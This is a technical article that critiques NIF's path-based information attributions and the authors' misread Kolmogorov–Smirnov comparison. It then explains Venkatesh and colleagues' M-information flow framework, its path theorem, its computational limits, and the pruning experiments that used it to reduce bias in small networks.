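A NIF graph has edges only between neighbouring layers, but anyone asking which inputs matter for a prediction wants one number for each input feature and class. Such a number is called a feature attribution. Davis and colleagues calculate it in two steps. They multiply the edge values along each route from the feature to the class, which gives a path score, and then add up the scores of all the routes:

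$$A_{ij} = \sum_{p \in P_{ij}} \; \prod_{l \in p} v_l.$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the set of paths from feature $i$ to class $j$, and $v_l$ is the value of edge $l$. This rule can be badly wrong even if every edge value is exact. NIF also came last in the only comparison with other attribution methods that Davis and colleagues published, although they interpreted the result as favorable to NIF.

### The rule as matrix multiplication

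Listing the paths is unnecessary. If we write the edge values between each pair of layers as a matrix, with a row for each neuron in the earlier layer and a column for each neuron in the later one, multiplying the matrices gives every attribution at once. For two features, two hidden neurons and two classes:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.2\\ 0.1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.1\\ 0.3 & 0.4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.54 & 0.16\\ 0.21 & 0.21\end{pmatrix}.$$

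The path from feature 1 to class 1 through the first hidden neuron has a score of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the path through the second has a score of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The total is 0.54, the top-left entry of the result.

This saves a lot of work in deeper networks. With four features, three classes and three hidden layers of 100 neurons, there are 12 million paths, but multiplying the matrices starting from the output end takes only about 61,000 multiplications.

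In a network without activation functions, the same formula applied to the weight matrices gives exactly how much each output changes when a feature rises by 1. If the first weight is 2 and the second is 3, a change of 1 becomes 2 and then 6. The formula doesn't work for information because a later neuron cannot multiply the number of bits it receives.

The edge formula as printed gives nearly the same value to every edge into a neuron. In the matrix form, this makes the rows of the first matrix nearly identical, so the rows of the result are too, and every feature gets almost the same attribution. The rest of this section assumes that the edge values have been corrected and that the true mutual information for each pair is known.

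### Multiplying along a path

Suppose a feature takes four values equally often, a hidden neuron copies it, and the output copies the hidden neuron. Each edge has 2 bits of mutual information, so multiplying them gives a path score of 4, but only 2 bits reach the output. A third copy would raise the score to 8. Multiplication gives the right answer for a fair coin only because each edge has 1 bit and 1 × 1 = 1.

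The score also depends on the unit. In nats, the two edges are 1.39 each and their product is 1.92, but 4 bits is 2.77 nats. In a plain feedforward network, the unit doesn't change the ranking of features, because all paths have the same number of edges. It would matter in networks with shortcuts that skip layers, which Davis and colleagues hoped to study. For example, a direct edge of 0.6 bits scores lower than a path of two 0.8-bit edges, which scores 0.64. In nats, the direct edge scores higher, at 0.42 compared with 0.31.

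Multiplying edge values can also underestimate the information a path carries. In a chain where each step flips a bit with probability 0.11, the mutual information across each edge is 0.5 bits, so multiplying over two steps gives 0.25. But two flips sometimes cancel, so the last bit differs from the first only 19.6% of the time, and the mutual information between them is 0.29 bits.

Information theory does use products to bound how much information survives along a chain. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys results on the contraction coefficient $\eta$ of a noisy step, which is the largest fraction of the information arriving at the step, about anything earlier, that can survive it. For a step that flips a bit with probability $\delta$, $\eta = (1-2\delta)^2$, which is 0.608 for $\delta = 0.11$. The second step receives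 0.5 bits, so it passes on at most 0.608 × 0.5 = 0.304 bits.

| Noisy steps | Product of edge values | Bound from contraction | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 2 | 0.25 bits | 0.304 bits | 0.287 bits |
| 5 | 0.031 bits | 0.069 bits | 0.061 bits |
| 10 | 0.001 bits | 0.0057 bits | 0.0050 bits |

After ten steps, the path score is about a fifth of the true value, while the contraction bound is still close.

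For some kinds of noise, the fractions multiply exactly. In an erasure channel, each step either passes on a value or replaces it with a blank. If half the values survive each of two steps, a quarter of a bit about a fair coin flip gets through both. Multiplying the edge values, 0.5 and 0.56 bits, would wrongly give 0.28, because the second value includes information about whether the input was already blank, which doesn't help identify the result of the flip.

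Polyanskiy and Wu also prove a result much like NIF's rule. In a network with one source, the fraction of information that reaches the target is at most the sum, over all paths, of the product of the contraction coefficients along each path. But the theorem uses fractions instead of bits, and it assigns them to nodes instead of pairs, so each coefficient describes everything that enters the node.

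The theorem's bound is also useless for an ordinary trained network. A deterministic neuron whose output varies at all has a coefficient of 1, because it transmits all the information its inputs carry about its output. Every path then has a product of 1, and the bound equals the number of paths. The bound could be informative only if the network had internal noise, as in the experiments of Goldfeld and colleagues.

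### Adding over paths

Addition also has a separate problem: it counts the same information several times. Suppose the result of a fair coin flip passes through one hidden neuron to an output that copies it, so the attribution is 1 bit. If we duplicate the hidden neuron and halve both outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, but the attribution doubles to 2 bits, twice the output's entropy, and with 100 copies it would be 100 bits.

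Duplication can change the ranking of features too. In the two-coin toy network, hidden neurons 1 and 2 both copy $A$, neuron 3 copies $B$, and the output is $A + 2B$. Each coin shares one bit with the output, but $A$ gets an attribution of 2 and $B$ gets 1. Half of $A$'s score comes from neuron 2, whose weight to the output is zero. Exact duplicates may be rare in trained networks, but neurons with overlapping information are common, so a feature can score highly just because many neurons respond to it.

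Polyanskiy and Wu's main theorem gives one way to avoid this when a network has noise. They imagine removing each node at random with probability $1-\eta$ and calculate the probability that at least one path from source to target survives, instead of adding path products. For two separate noisy copies of the source, each with $\eta = 0.6$, the probability that at least one copy survives is 0.84, whereas adding gives 1.2, which is too large to be a fraction of a whole.

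Paths can also cancel, which a sum of positive numbers cannot represent. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1. Hidden neuron 1 computes $x_1 + x_2$, hidden neuron 2 copies $x_2$, and the output subtracts the second from the first, which leaves $x_1$.

| Path | First edge | Second edge | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ through neuron 1 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.25 |
| $x_2$ through neuron 1 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.25 |
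| $x_2$ through neuron 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |

The output equals $x_1$ regardless of $x_2$, yet the two features get the same attribution. Rescaling the attributions could not fix this error, because it would not separate the relevant feature from the irrelevant one.

### The weakest link

The data processing inequality gives a better-founded rule for a single chain. Suppose $T_0, T_1, \dots, T_L$ are such that each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. For any link in the chain, from $T_k$ to $T_{k+1}$,

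$$I(T_0;T_L) \le I(T_k;T_L) \le I(T_k;T_{k+1}).$$

The first step holds because $T_0$ can affect $T_L$ only through $T_k$, and the second because $T_L$ is a processed version of $T_{k+1}$. This is true of every link, so the chain carries at most as much information as the link with the least mutual information. For the four-valued feature, this bound is 2 bits, which is exact. For the two noisy steps, it is 0.5 bits, well above the actual 0.29 bits.

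Venkatesh and colleagues used a path rule of this form, scoring each path by its smallest edge and picking the path with the highest score. Their edge values were weight sizes multiplied by a ratio of two information flows, not mutual information between neurons. One flow was about a protected attribute such as sex, and the other was about the correct label. The inequality doesn't apply to such ratios, so the rule is a heuristic, and they used it as one to choose which connections to weaken.

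The rule has some practical advantages when applied to mutual information. Duplicating a neuron doesn't change the best score, and the choice of path is the same whether the edges are in bits or nats. We also don't have to list the paths, because we can multiply the matrices as before, but take the smaller of two values instead of multiplying them and the largest of the results instead of adding them.

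The next table compares both rules with the true mutual information, in bits. In the Gaussian row, the neuron $Y = 2X_1 + X_2$ feeds a second neuron that mixes $Y$ with a new independent input in the same proportion, so each edge has a value of 1.16 bits.

| Feature | NIF's sum of products | Best path by smallest edge | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-valued, copied twice | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Bit with two noisy steps | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
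| Gaussian with two mixing steps | 1.35 | 1.16 | 0.74 |
| Coin through two identical neurons | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1$, which the output equals | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_2$, which cancels out | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the row for $x_1$, the smallest edge is below the true value, so it is no longer an upper bound. The derivation required all the information to pass through the chain, but here the output also receives neuron 2, which removes $x_2$ from the sum.

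No other way of combining the edge values can fix this completely, because two networks can have identical edge values and different totals. Suppose a feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. One ReLU neuron outputs the feature's positive part, another outputs the size of its negative part, and the output neuron subtracts the second from the first to recover the feature. Each of the four edges has a value of 1.5 bits, and the mutual information between the feature and the output is 2 bits.

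Now suppose a feature is 0 half the time and 1 or 2 a quarter of the time each. Two identical neurons copy it, and the output averages them. All four edges are again 1.5 bits, but this time the feature shares only 1.5 bits with the output. Any rule that uses only the edge values has to give both networks the same answer, so it is wrong for at least one of them. (NIF's rule gives 4.5 for both.)

### SHAP and Integrated Gradients

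Davis and colleagues compared NIF's attributions with those of two established methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both methods explain the network's answer for one input by comparing that input with a reference input, often all zeros. They use the network's function directly instead of statistical dependence between neurons.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, builds on Shapley values from game theory. We start from the reference input and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is switched, taken over all possible orders. With many features there are too many orders to try, so the kernel version of SHAP fits a linear model to the outputs for a sample of partly switched inputs.

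Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan in the same year, moves all the features together in a straight line from the reference $x'$ to the actual input $x$. It adds up the slope of the output $F$ with respect to each feature along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the network where $x_2$ cancels out, suppose the input has both coins at 1 and the reference has both at 0. Whichever coin is switched on first, switching on $x_1$ raises the output by 1 and switching on $x_2$ leaves it unchanged. Along the line from the reference to the input, the slope is always 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Both methods therefore assign 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, whereas NIF's rule gave a tie between them.

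When two features matter only in combination, the methods must split the credit between them. For example, the output $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 only when both coins are 1. SHAP gives each coin 0.5, because whichever coin is added second raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients also gives each 0.5, because the slope is 0 for the first half of the line and 1 for the second half.

When computed exactly, SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the actual input and the reference input. NIF's attributions have no such total to check against, and they have no sign, so they cannot show whether a feature counted for or against a class. However, SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores depend on the reference input, and neither method describes the paths inside the network, which was NIF's original purpose.

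### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison

Davis and colleagues judged the three methods by how closely their attributions matched the raw mutual information between the input features and the output classes, as measured by the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each set of values, we plot the share at or below each number. The test statistic $D$ is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. It is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if every value in one set is below every value in the other.

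| Attribution method | Statistic $D$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 0.996 |
| SHAP | 0.75 | 0.107 |
| NIF | 1.0 | 0.011 |

From these figures, Davis and colleagues concluded that NIF's attributions and the raw mutual information probably came from the same distribution, and that NIF had beaten the other two methods. They interpreted the test backwards. A large statistic and a small p-value are evidence against a shared distribution, according to the documentation of SciPy, a scientific library for Python. NIF's statistic of 1.0 is the worst possible result, because none of its values overlap with the raw mutual information. Integrated Gradients is the closest of the three methods to the raw mutual information.

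The p-values also reveal how many numbers went into the test. A 2012 mailing-list post by josef.pktd, in *ks_2samp is not giving the same results as ks.test in R*, gives the formula SciPy used at the time for samples of $n_1$ and $n_2$ values:

$$\lambda = \Big(e + 0.12 + \frac{0.11}{e}\Big)D, \qquad e = \sqrt{\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}}.$$

The result goes into the Kolmogorov distribution, for which SciPy's *KStwo Distribution* gives a series. It makes the p-value

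$$p = 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(-1)^{k-1}e^{-2k^2\lambda^2}.$$

With four values in each set, $e = \sqrt2$ and $\lambda = 1.612\,D$. The last column below comes from counting the ways to interleave the two sets. If the sets had the same distribution, all 70 ways would be equally likely, and only 2 of them have no overlap.

| Method | $\lambda$ | p from the formula | Published p | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
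| NIF | 1.612 | 0.0111 | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| SHAP | 1.209 | 0.1075 | 0.107 | 0.229 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.403 | 0.9969 | 0.996 | 1 |

All three published values match the formula's results truncated to three decimals. Comparing a set of three numbers with a set of six would give the same $e$, but the gaps would then be multiples of 1/6, so the statistic could not be 0.25. The comparison almost certainly used four numbers per method.

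The formula is also a poor approximation for so few values. The post quotes advice that it is reasonably accurate when $n_1n_2/(n_1+n_2)$ is at least 4, and here it is 2. Four years later, Moy (2016), in *KS 2-sample p-value*, asked where the formula came from, and SciPy switched to exact values for small samples in version 1.3.0. The exact p-value for NIF is 0.029, which is weaker evidence against it but still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The exact value of 1 for Integrated Gradients doesn't prove a match, because two sets of four values without ties always have a gap of at least 0.25.

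Iris and Banknote, the datasets in the 2019 version, both have four input features. The ICASSP version attributes the same table to a convolutional network trained on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. With 784 values per method, a statistic of 0.25 would have a p-value below 10<sup>−20</sup> instead of 0.996. Comparing the ten digit classes wouldn't explain the table either, since the statistic would then be a multiple of 0.1. Davis and colleagues could have compared only four numbers from the MNIST network and got the same three statistics, but it seems much more likely that the table was left over from the earlier experiments.

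Even with the correct reading, this is a bad test of feature attributions, because it ignores which feature has which value. Suppose the raw mutual information and two attribution methods give these scores:

| Feature | Raw mutual information | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 |

Method P gets a statistic of 1 although it ranks the features perfectly, because its scores are on a different scale, while Method Q gets 0 although it ranks them in exactly the wrong order. So the published table doesn't show that NIF ranks features badly. NIF's path scores may just be on another scale, as we would expect from multiplying and adding bits. The test also assumes independent samples, which is doubtful for values that all come from the same network and data.

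A rank correlation would be a fairer measure, but four features are too few for it, because a random order matches perfectly one time in 24. Using raw mutual information as the standard is also odd, because anyone who wants it can estimate it directly. For the Iris network with one hidden layer, this takes 12 estimates, one for each feature-class pair, while NIF needs 35 edge values before any multiplication.

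## Tracing information about one chosen variable

Pairwise edge values can't always show how much information a feature shares with an output. M-information flow instead classifies each edge by whether it carries information about a chosen message $M$, such as the correct label. Venkatesh and colleagues proved that the edges carrying this information always form an unbroken path from the input to any output that depends on $M$. But classifying edges exactly requires a search that is feasible only for small layers, and the numerical score they later used on trained networks doesn't guarantee such a path. In their tests, the score predicted the effect of removing connections moderately well in networks with three neurons per hidden layer, and hardly at all in a deeper one.

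### The broken telephone

The framework describes a brain circuit or a computer as a graph whose nodes work in discrete time steps. At each step, a node receives values on its incoming edges, may add its own random noise, and sends a result along each outgoing edge. Every edge therefore carries a random variable. A node can also send a value to itself, which represents memory. The message enters only at the first step. In a feedforward network, layers replace time steps, and the nodes usually have no memory or internal noise.

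Before choosing a definition of information flow, Venkatesh and colleagues require that if no edge carries information about $M$ at one step, no edge carries it at any later step. They call this the Broken Telephone property, after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Several natural definitions violate it.

### Three definitions that fail

Under the simplest definition, an edge carries information about $M$ if its mutual information with $M$ is positive. To see how this fails, let $M$ and $Z$ be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. XOR, written $\oplus$, gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match.

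| $M$ | $Z$ | $M \oplus Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose one edge carries $M \oplus Z$ and another carries $Z$. Whatever the value of $M$, each edge is 0 half the time, so neither edge alone has any information about $M$. But the node that receives both can recover $M$ exactly by applying XOR again. Under the simplest definition, the message disappears from every edge and then reappears one step later. Cryptographers use this trick to hide messages from eavesdroppers, and some communication networks need it to reach their full capacity.

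We could also count an edge if it gives information about $M$ once we know one other edge, but this isn't enough in general. It works for a single mask, because $M \oplus Z$ determines $M$ once we know $Z$. But a sender can mask the message with two random bits and transmit $M \oplus Z_1 \oplus Z_2$, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ on three edges. Knowing any one of these edges still leaves at least one random bit unknown, so the conditional mutual information is zero for every pair.

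Conditioning on all the other edges at once solves that case but fails when two edges carry $M \oplus Z$ and two carry $Z$. Each edge then has an exact copy among the others, so once we know the others, the edge we are testing cannot add any information.

The next table gives the conditional mutual information between $M$ and any one edge. The last row duplicates all three edges of the two-coin case, and every definition so far fails on it, even when the definitions are combined.

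| What the edges carry | Alone | Given the best single other edge | Given all other edges | Given the best subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M \oplus Z$, $Z$ | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| $M \oplus Z_1 \oplus Z_2$, $Z_1$, $Z_2$ | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| $M \oplus Z$ and $Z$, twice each | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| $M \oplus Z_1 \oplus Z_2$, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, twice each | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

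The last column is the definition that Venkatesh and colleagues adopted. An edge $E$ has M-information flow if there is some subset $S$ of the other edges at the same step for which

$$I\big(M; X(E) \mid X(S)\big) > 0,$$

where $X(E)$ is the value on the edge and $X(S)$ the values on the subset. The subset can be empty, so any edge that depends on $M$ by itself qualifies.

The chain rule shows why this is enough. For edges numbered 1 to $n$,

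$$I(M; X_1, \dots, X_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(M; X_i \mid X_1, \dots, X_{i-1}).$$

Each term on the right conditions on a subset of the other edges. If no edge has M-information flow, every term is zero, and the edges taken together are independent of $M$. Later steps depend on $M$ only through these edges, so by the data processing inequality they are also independent of $M$.

### Unbroken paths

The Broken Telephone property guarantees only that some edge at each step carries the message. Venkatesh and colleagues also proved a stronger result: if the output of a node depends on $M$, some path from an input node to that node has M-information flow on every edge.

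The natural proof would start at the output and work backwards, one node at a time. It doesn't work, because an edge leaving a node can have M-information flow when none of the edges entering it do. They instead suppose that no such path exists and derive a contradiction:

1. Put the input nodes, and every node reachable from them along edges with M-information flow, in one group. Put all other nodes, including the output, in a second group.
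2. No edge from the first group to the second has M-information flow, or its endpoint would have been in the first group.
3. The earliest nodes in the second group receive values only from the first group, if they receive any. These values are independent of $M$, even taken together, so what the nodes send on is independent of $M$ as well.
4. Later nodes in the second group also receive values from earlier nodes in their own group. Those values are independent of $M$, and the edges from the first group add nothing to them, because their conditional mutual information is zero given any subset. Nothing in the second group ever depends on $M$, which contradicts the assumption about the output.

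A depth-first search can then find the paths. It starts at the output, follows only edges with M-information flow back towards the input, and discards every branch that ends before it reaches an input node. The running time is proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of edges. Five layers of 100 neurons have 500 nodes and 40,000 edges, which a computer can search easily, but determining which edges have M-information flow is hard.

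The butterfly network, a standard example from communications engineering, shows how the search excludes an edge that has flow about a message it doesn't carry. A source sends message $M_1$ down the left side and $M_2$ down the right. A node in the middle receives both and sends $M_1 \oplus M_2$ to the receivers at the bottom of each side. The left receiver can work out $M_2$ from $M_1$ and $M_1 \oplus M_2$. Once the middle node has mixed the two messages, the left edge has flow about $M_2$, although it carries only $M_1$. No earlier edge on the left has flow about $M_2$, so the algorithm treats this branch as a dead end. The only path it finds for $M_2$ to the left receiver is the one through the middle, which is the route the message took.

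The paths also depend on which message we trace. Venkatesh and colleagues traced a small network that computes the Fourier transform of four numbers. When the message determined whether the input was 0, 0, 0, 0 or 1, 0, 1, 0, information about it flowed through only part of the network. If the message could be any four numbers, information about it would flow along every edge. We therefore learn little about how a network divides its work from tracing a broad message such as "the whole image".

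### Edges with no causal link to the message

In the XOR example, the node that generates and sends $Z$ receives no information about $M$, yet its outgoing edge has M-information flow. Venkatesh and colleagues call such a node an orphan. They accept orphans because one can't distinguish the two edges from recordings. $M \oplus Z$ and $Z$ are both fair coin flips, and neither reveals anything about $M$ unless it is combined with the other, when they determine $M$ completely. A definition that uses only these recordings must count both edges or neither, and counting neither would break the path.

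The search usually removes orphans, but it can also remove the wrong edge. Suppose one edge carries $M \oplus Z$ and the only other edge carries both $M$ and $Z$ (a single neuron could output $M + 2Z$). The second edge determines $M$, so given that edge, the first has no M-information flow. If the second route then drops $M$ and passes on only $Z$, the receiver recovers $M$ from $M \oplus Z$ and $Z$ as before. The unbroken path ends with the edge that carries $Z$, and the search discards the whole route that carries $M \oplus Z$.

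*How else can we define Information Flow in Neural Circuits?*, a follow-up paper by Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, describes this case as highly counterintuitive and very unlikely in practice. It considers two alternative definitions. The first conditions on functions of the other edges' values, so we could condition on $Z$ alone even when an edge carries both $M$ and $Z$. The second is counterfactual influence, which an edge has if changing $M$ would change the edge's value for some fixed setting of all the other random quantities. Flipping $M$ flips $M \oplus Z$ but not $Z$, so an edge carrying $M \oplus Z$ has counterfactual influence and an edge carrying only $Z$ does not.

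| What the edges carry | M-information flow | Conditioning on functions | Counterfactual influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M \oplus Z$; $Z$ | Both | Both | $M \oplus Z$ only |
| $M \oplus Z$; $M$ with $Z$ | $M$ with $Z$ only | Both | Both |
| $M \oplus Z_2$; $M$ with $Z_1$; $Z_1$ | $M$ with $Z_1$ only | $M$ with $Z_1$; $Z_1$ | $M \oplus Z_2$; $M$ with $Z_1$ |

Counterfactual influence guarantees paths and has no orphans. It has a flaw too: in the last row it includes $M \oplus Z_2$, although $M$ can never be decoded from that edge because $Z_2$ no longer exists anywhere in the system. Venkatesh and colleagues proved that no measure based on recordings alone can both guarantee paths and always agree with counterfactual influence.

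Counterfactual influence has been suggested for artificial networks, where researchers can rerun the computation with a different message. This makes sense if the message is part of the input. It is much less clear how to do this for a message such as a person's sex in census data, because someone has to decide which other features, such as working hours, would change with it.

### The number of subsets

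Checking one neuron in a layer of $n$ may require trying all $2^{n-1}$ subsets of the other $n-1$ neurons.

| Neurons in the layer | Subsets for each neuron |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 20 | 524,288 |
| 100 | 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> |

At a billion subsets per second, the full search for a single neuron in a layer of 100 would take about 20 trillion years. Venkatesh and colleagues recommend trying the empty subset first, then single neurons, then pairs, and stopping at the first positive result. This saves time for neurons that carry information about the message on their own, but ruling out flow in a neuron still takes the full search. Venkatesh and colleagues also point out that brain circuits are often sparse. For example, a well-known 11-node model of the brain's reward network has 17 of 121 possible connections. Sparsity doesn't help with an ordinary feedforward network, because its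 layers are fully connected.

Testing more subsets also produces more false positives. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level, a neuron with no flow would have an 81% chance of passing at least one. The tests overlap, so the real figure would differ, but some correction is necessary. For a layer of 100 neurons, the Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 8 × 10<sup>−32</sup>, which a weak dependence could not meet with any realistic dataset.

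Recording only some of the neurons can miss information about $M$, because an unrecorded neuron may carry the $Z$ needed to recover $M$ from $M \oplus Z$. A partial check is to compare the recorded neurons in consecutive layers. If those in the later layer have information about $M$ that those in the earlier layer lack, some unrecorded neuron must have supplied it. Passing this check does not prove that the recordings are complete, since an unrecorded neuron may carry information that the recorded ones also have.

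Even with a faster search, the path algorithm would return almost the whole of a trained network if given enough data. Hardly any neuron in such a network is exactly independent of a label, so nearly every edge would have M-information flow. Deciding which neurons matter requires measuring how much flow each one has.

### A score for trained networks

Venkatesh and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2021. All the outgoing edges of a neuron carry the same activation multiplied by different weights, so they contain the same information. The score therefore starts with the neuron $V$ and takes the largest value over all subsets $S$ of its layer:

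$$F_M(V) = \max_{S}\, I\big(M; X(V) \mid X(S)\big).$$

An outgoing edge with weight $w$ gets the score $|w|\,F_M(V)$. The researchers call this weighting a heuristic, based on the idea that a larger weight gives the neuron more influence on the next one.

Taking the maximum gives each edge full credit for joint information. In the XOR example, both edges would score 1 bit, which adds up to 2 bits for a one-bit message. Taking the maximum also never lowers a neuron's score for being redundant. If ten neurons all copy $M$, each scores 1 bit, although nine of them are unnecessary.

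The edge scores also depend on how the weights are scaled. In a network with ReLU or leaky ReLU neurons, we can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's output. The neuron's information stays the same too, but the scores of its incoming edges double and those of its outgoing edges halve. So rescaling can change the ranking of edges without changing what the network does. Using each edge's share of the variation in the receiving neuron's total, instead of its raw weight, would prevent this.

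The path guarantee no longer holds when a score with a cut-off replaces the yes/no property. Suppose 101 neurons are separate noisy records of a fair coin, each right 55% of the time. Each shares 0.007 bits with the coin, and conditioning on the others cannot raise this, because the errors are independent. A neuron in the next layer that takes a majority vote is right about 84% of the time, which gives it 0.37 bits. With a cut-off of 0.01 bits, this neuron would count as carrying the message but no neuron in the first layer would, which is what the Broken Telephone property was meant to rule out.

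### The pruning experiments

Venkatesh and colleagues wanted to know whether neuroscientists could use information flows measured from recordings to decide where to intervene in a brain circuit. Suitable brain data did not exist, so they used small neural networks that had learned an unwanted bias. They traced two messages, the correct label and a protected attribute such as sex. Removing edges with a lot of flow about the label should reduce accuracy, and removing edges with a lot of flow about the protected attribute should reduce bias. They measured bias by how accurately one could guess the protected attribute from the network's output, so 50% means no bias.

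| Data | Task | Protected attribute | Hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Predict a yes/no label from three features | A random bit | One of 3 neurons |
| Adult (1994 US census) | Predict income above or below $50,000 | Sex | One of 3, or two of 3 each |
| MNIST | Distinguish 4s and 9s from 5s and 8s | Odd or even digit | Five of 6 each |

In the synthetic data, two features were informative about the label only when the protected bit was 1, while the third was equally informative for either value of the bit. For each set-up, the researchers trained 100 networks from different random starting weights. They estimated information with the classifier bound based on Fano's inequality, except on MNIST, where they used correlations. With a curved-boundary classifier, training and analysing the 100 synthetic-data networks took 11.5 hours, even though each had only three hidden neurons.

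In one experiment, each edge was removed completely and then restored, and the change in the output was compared with the edge's score. The table gives the correlation for each layer of edges, from the first measured to the last. A negative number means removing edges with higher scores tended to reduce accuracy or bias more.

| Network | Label flow and accuracy | Protected-attribute flow and bias |
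|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
| Adult, one hidden layer | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Adult, two hidden layers | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| MNIST | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, 0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, 0.03, 0.12 |

The score was a useful guide in the early layers of the small networks but was almost always weak in the last layer. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute this weakness to the two output neurons carrying the same answer, so that cutting an edge to one leaves the other intact. On MNIST, the score predicted very little. Even the strongest correlation, −0.19, accounts for less than 4% of the variation. Several of these correlations are still highly significant, mostly because 100 networks with 36 edges between each pair of hidden layers provide 3,600 data points. The researchers suggest that single edges hardly matter in a network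 of this size. If so, the method already works poorly at six neurons per layer, and most networks in use are far larger.

The correlations also don't show how much of the success in small networks comes from the information and how much from the size of the weight, which the score includes. Removing a large weight would be expected to change the output more, whatever information it carries. Venkatesh and colleagues did not report how well weight size alone predicts the effect.

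The second experiment was to gradually shrink the weights of the neurons, edges or paths with the highest ratio of protected-attribute flow to label flow. On the synthetic data, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points while accuracy fell by only 2. Reversing the ratio made bias rise before accuracy fell. The results on the Adult data were similar, although reversing the ratio raised bias only modestly. On Adult, shrinking whole neurons worked better than shrinking the same number of separate edges.

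They also ran a control on the smaller Adult network, choosing neurons or edges at random. The results fell between those for the two ratios. For neurons, this is better evidence than the correlations, because the ranking of neurons doesn't use weights. But the choice was among only three hidden neurons and three inputs. The control therefore shows that the flows contain some useful information, but not that they could be used to find the right target among thousands.

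The larger datasets can't show as good a trade-off between accuracy and bias as the synthetic data, however information flows through the network, because their labels are correlated with the protected attribute. In the synthetic data, the two were independent, so a network could in principle be perfectly accurate with no bias. In the digit data, two thirds of the 4s and 9s were 9s and two thirds of the 5s and 8s were 8s, so knowing the correct label is enough to guess correctly whether the digit is odd or even 66.7% of the time. The trained networks were about 98% accurate and had a bias of around 65%, almost exactly what correct answers would produce. Reducing bias below 66.7% adds at least one point of error per point of bias, so a bias of 55% would mean an accuracy of 88% at best. The Adult sample has the same two-to-one skew between sex and income.

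Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that M-information flow can suggest targets for interventions. This seems reasonable for small networks, though they acknowledge large variation in the results. They did not intend the method for making real systems fair, and say that approaches that include bias in the training objective would probably do much better.

### An unused neuron and a gate

The researchers tested the question empirically because they knew that flow cannot, in general, predict the effect of interventions. They give a counterexample in each direction.

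The first is an unused neuron, like neuron 2 in the earlier toy network, which has information about the message but whose outgoing weights are all zero. The edge score handles this simple case correctly because it multiplies by the weight, giving zero, but the neuron score does not. Neither score detects a neuron whose effects cancel out two layers later.

A neuron can also have no flow and still control whether the message gets through. Let the message $M$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let one neuron carry it. A second neuron, the gate, outputs $W$, which is 0 or −2 with equal probability and independent of $M$. A ReLU neuron in the next layer computes $\max(0, M + W)$. This equals $M$ when $W$ is 0 and is always 0 when $W$ is −2, so changing $W$ has a large effect. The gate still has no M-information flow, because $W$ gives no information about $M$, either alone or in addition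 to the neuron that carries $M$.

| Gate | Output | Information about $M$ in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Works normally | $M$ or 0, depending on $W$ | 0.31 bits |
| Fixed at 0 | Always $M$ | 1 bit |
| Fixed at its mean, −1 | Always 0 | 0 bits |

The two standard forms of ablation thus have opposite effects on the same neuron, and its score of zero predicts neither.

Tracing the network's own answer as the message, instead of $M$, can reveal the gate. The gate alone has 0.31 bits of information about the answer, and 0.5 bits once we know $M$. The 2020 framework allows a message defined at the output, but then the path theorem no longer holds in reverse. An internal node and the output may receive information from the same earlier source by separate routes, so they can share information without any path between them.

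### Uses and extensions since 2021

*Information Flows Reveal Computational Mechanisms of RNNs in Contextual Decision-making* (Mahon and Venkatesh, 2023) applies M-information flow to a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself over time. The original framework covers such loops by treating each time step as a new layer. The network had learned a task from an earlier study of monkeys, in which a context signal determines whether the colour or the movement of dots on a screen is the relevant feature. This is close to the gating problem, since the context carries no information about the dots but determines which information is relevant. Mahon and Venkatesh report that the flows showed individual units specialising, revealed how context selects the right response, and predicted what the network would do after interventions. The result is encouraging because context is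 itself a message here, so gates that depend on it can have flow.

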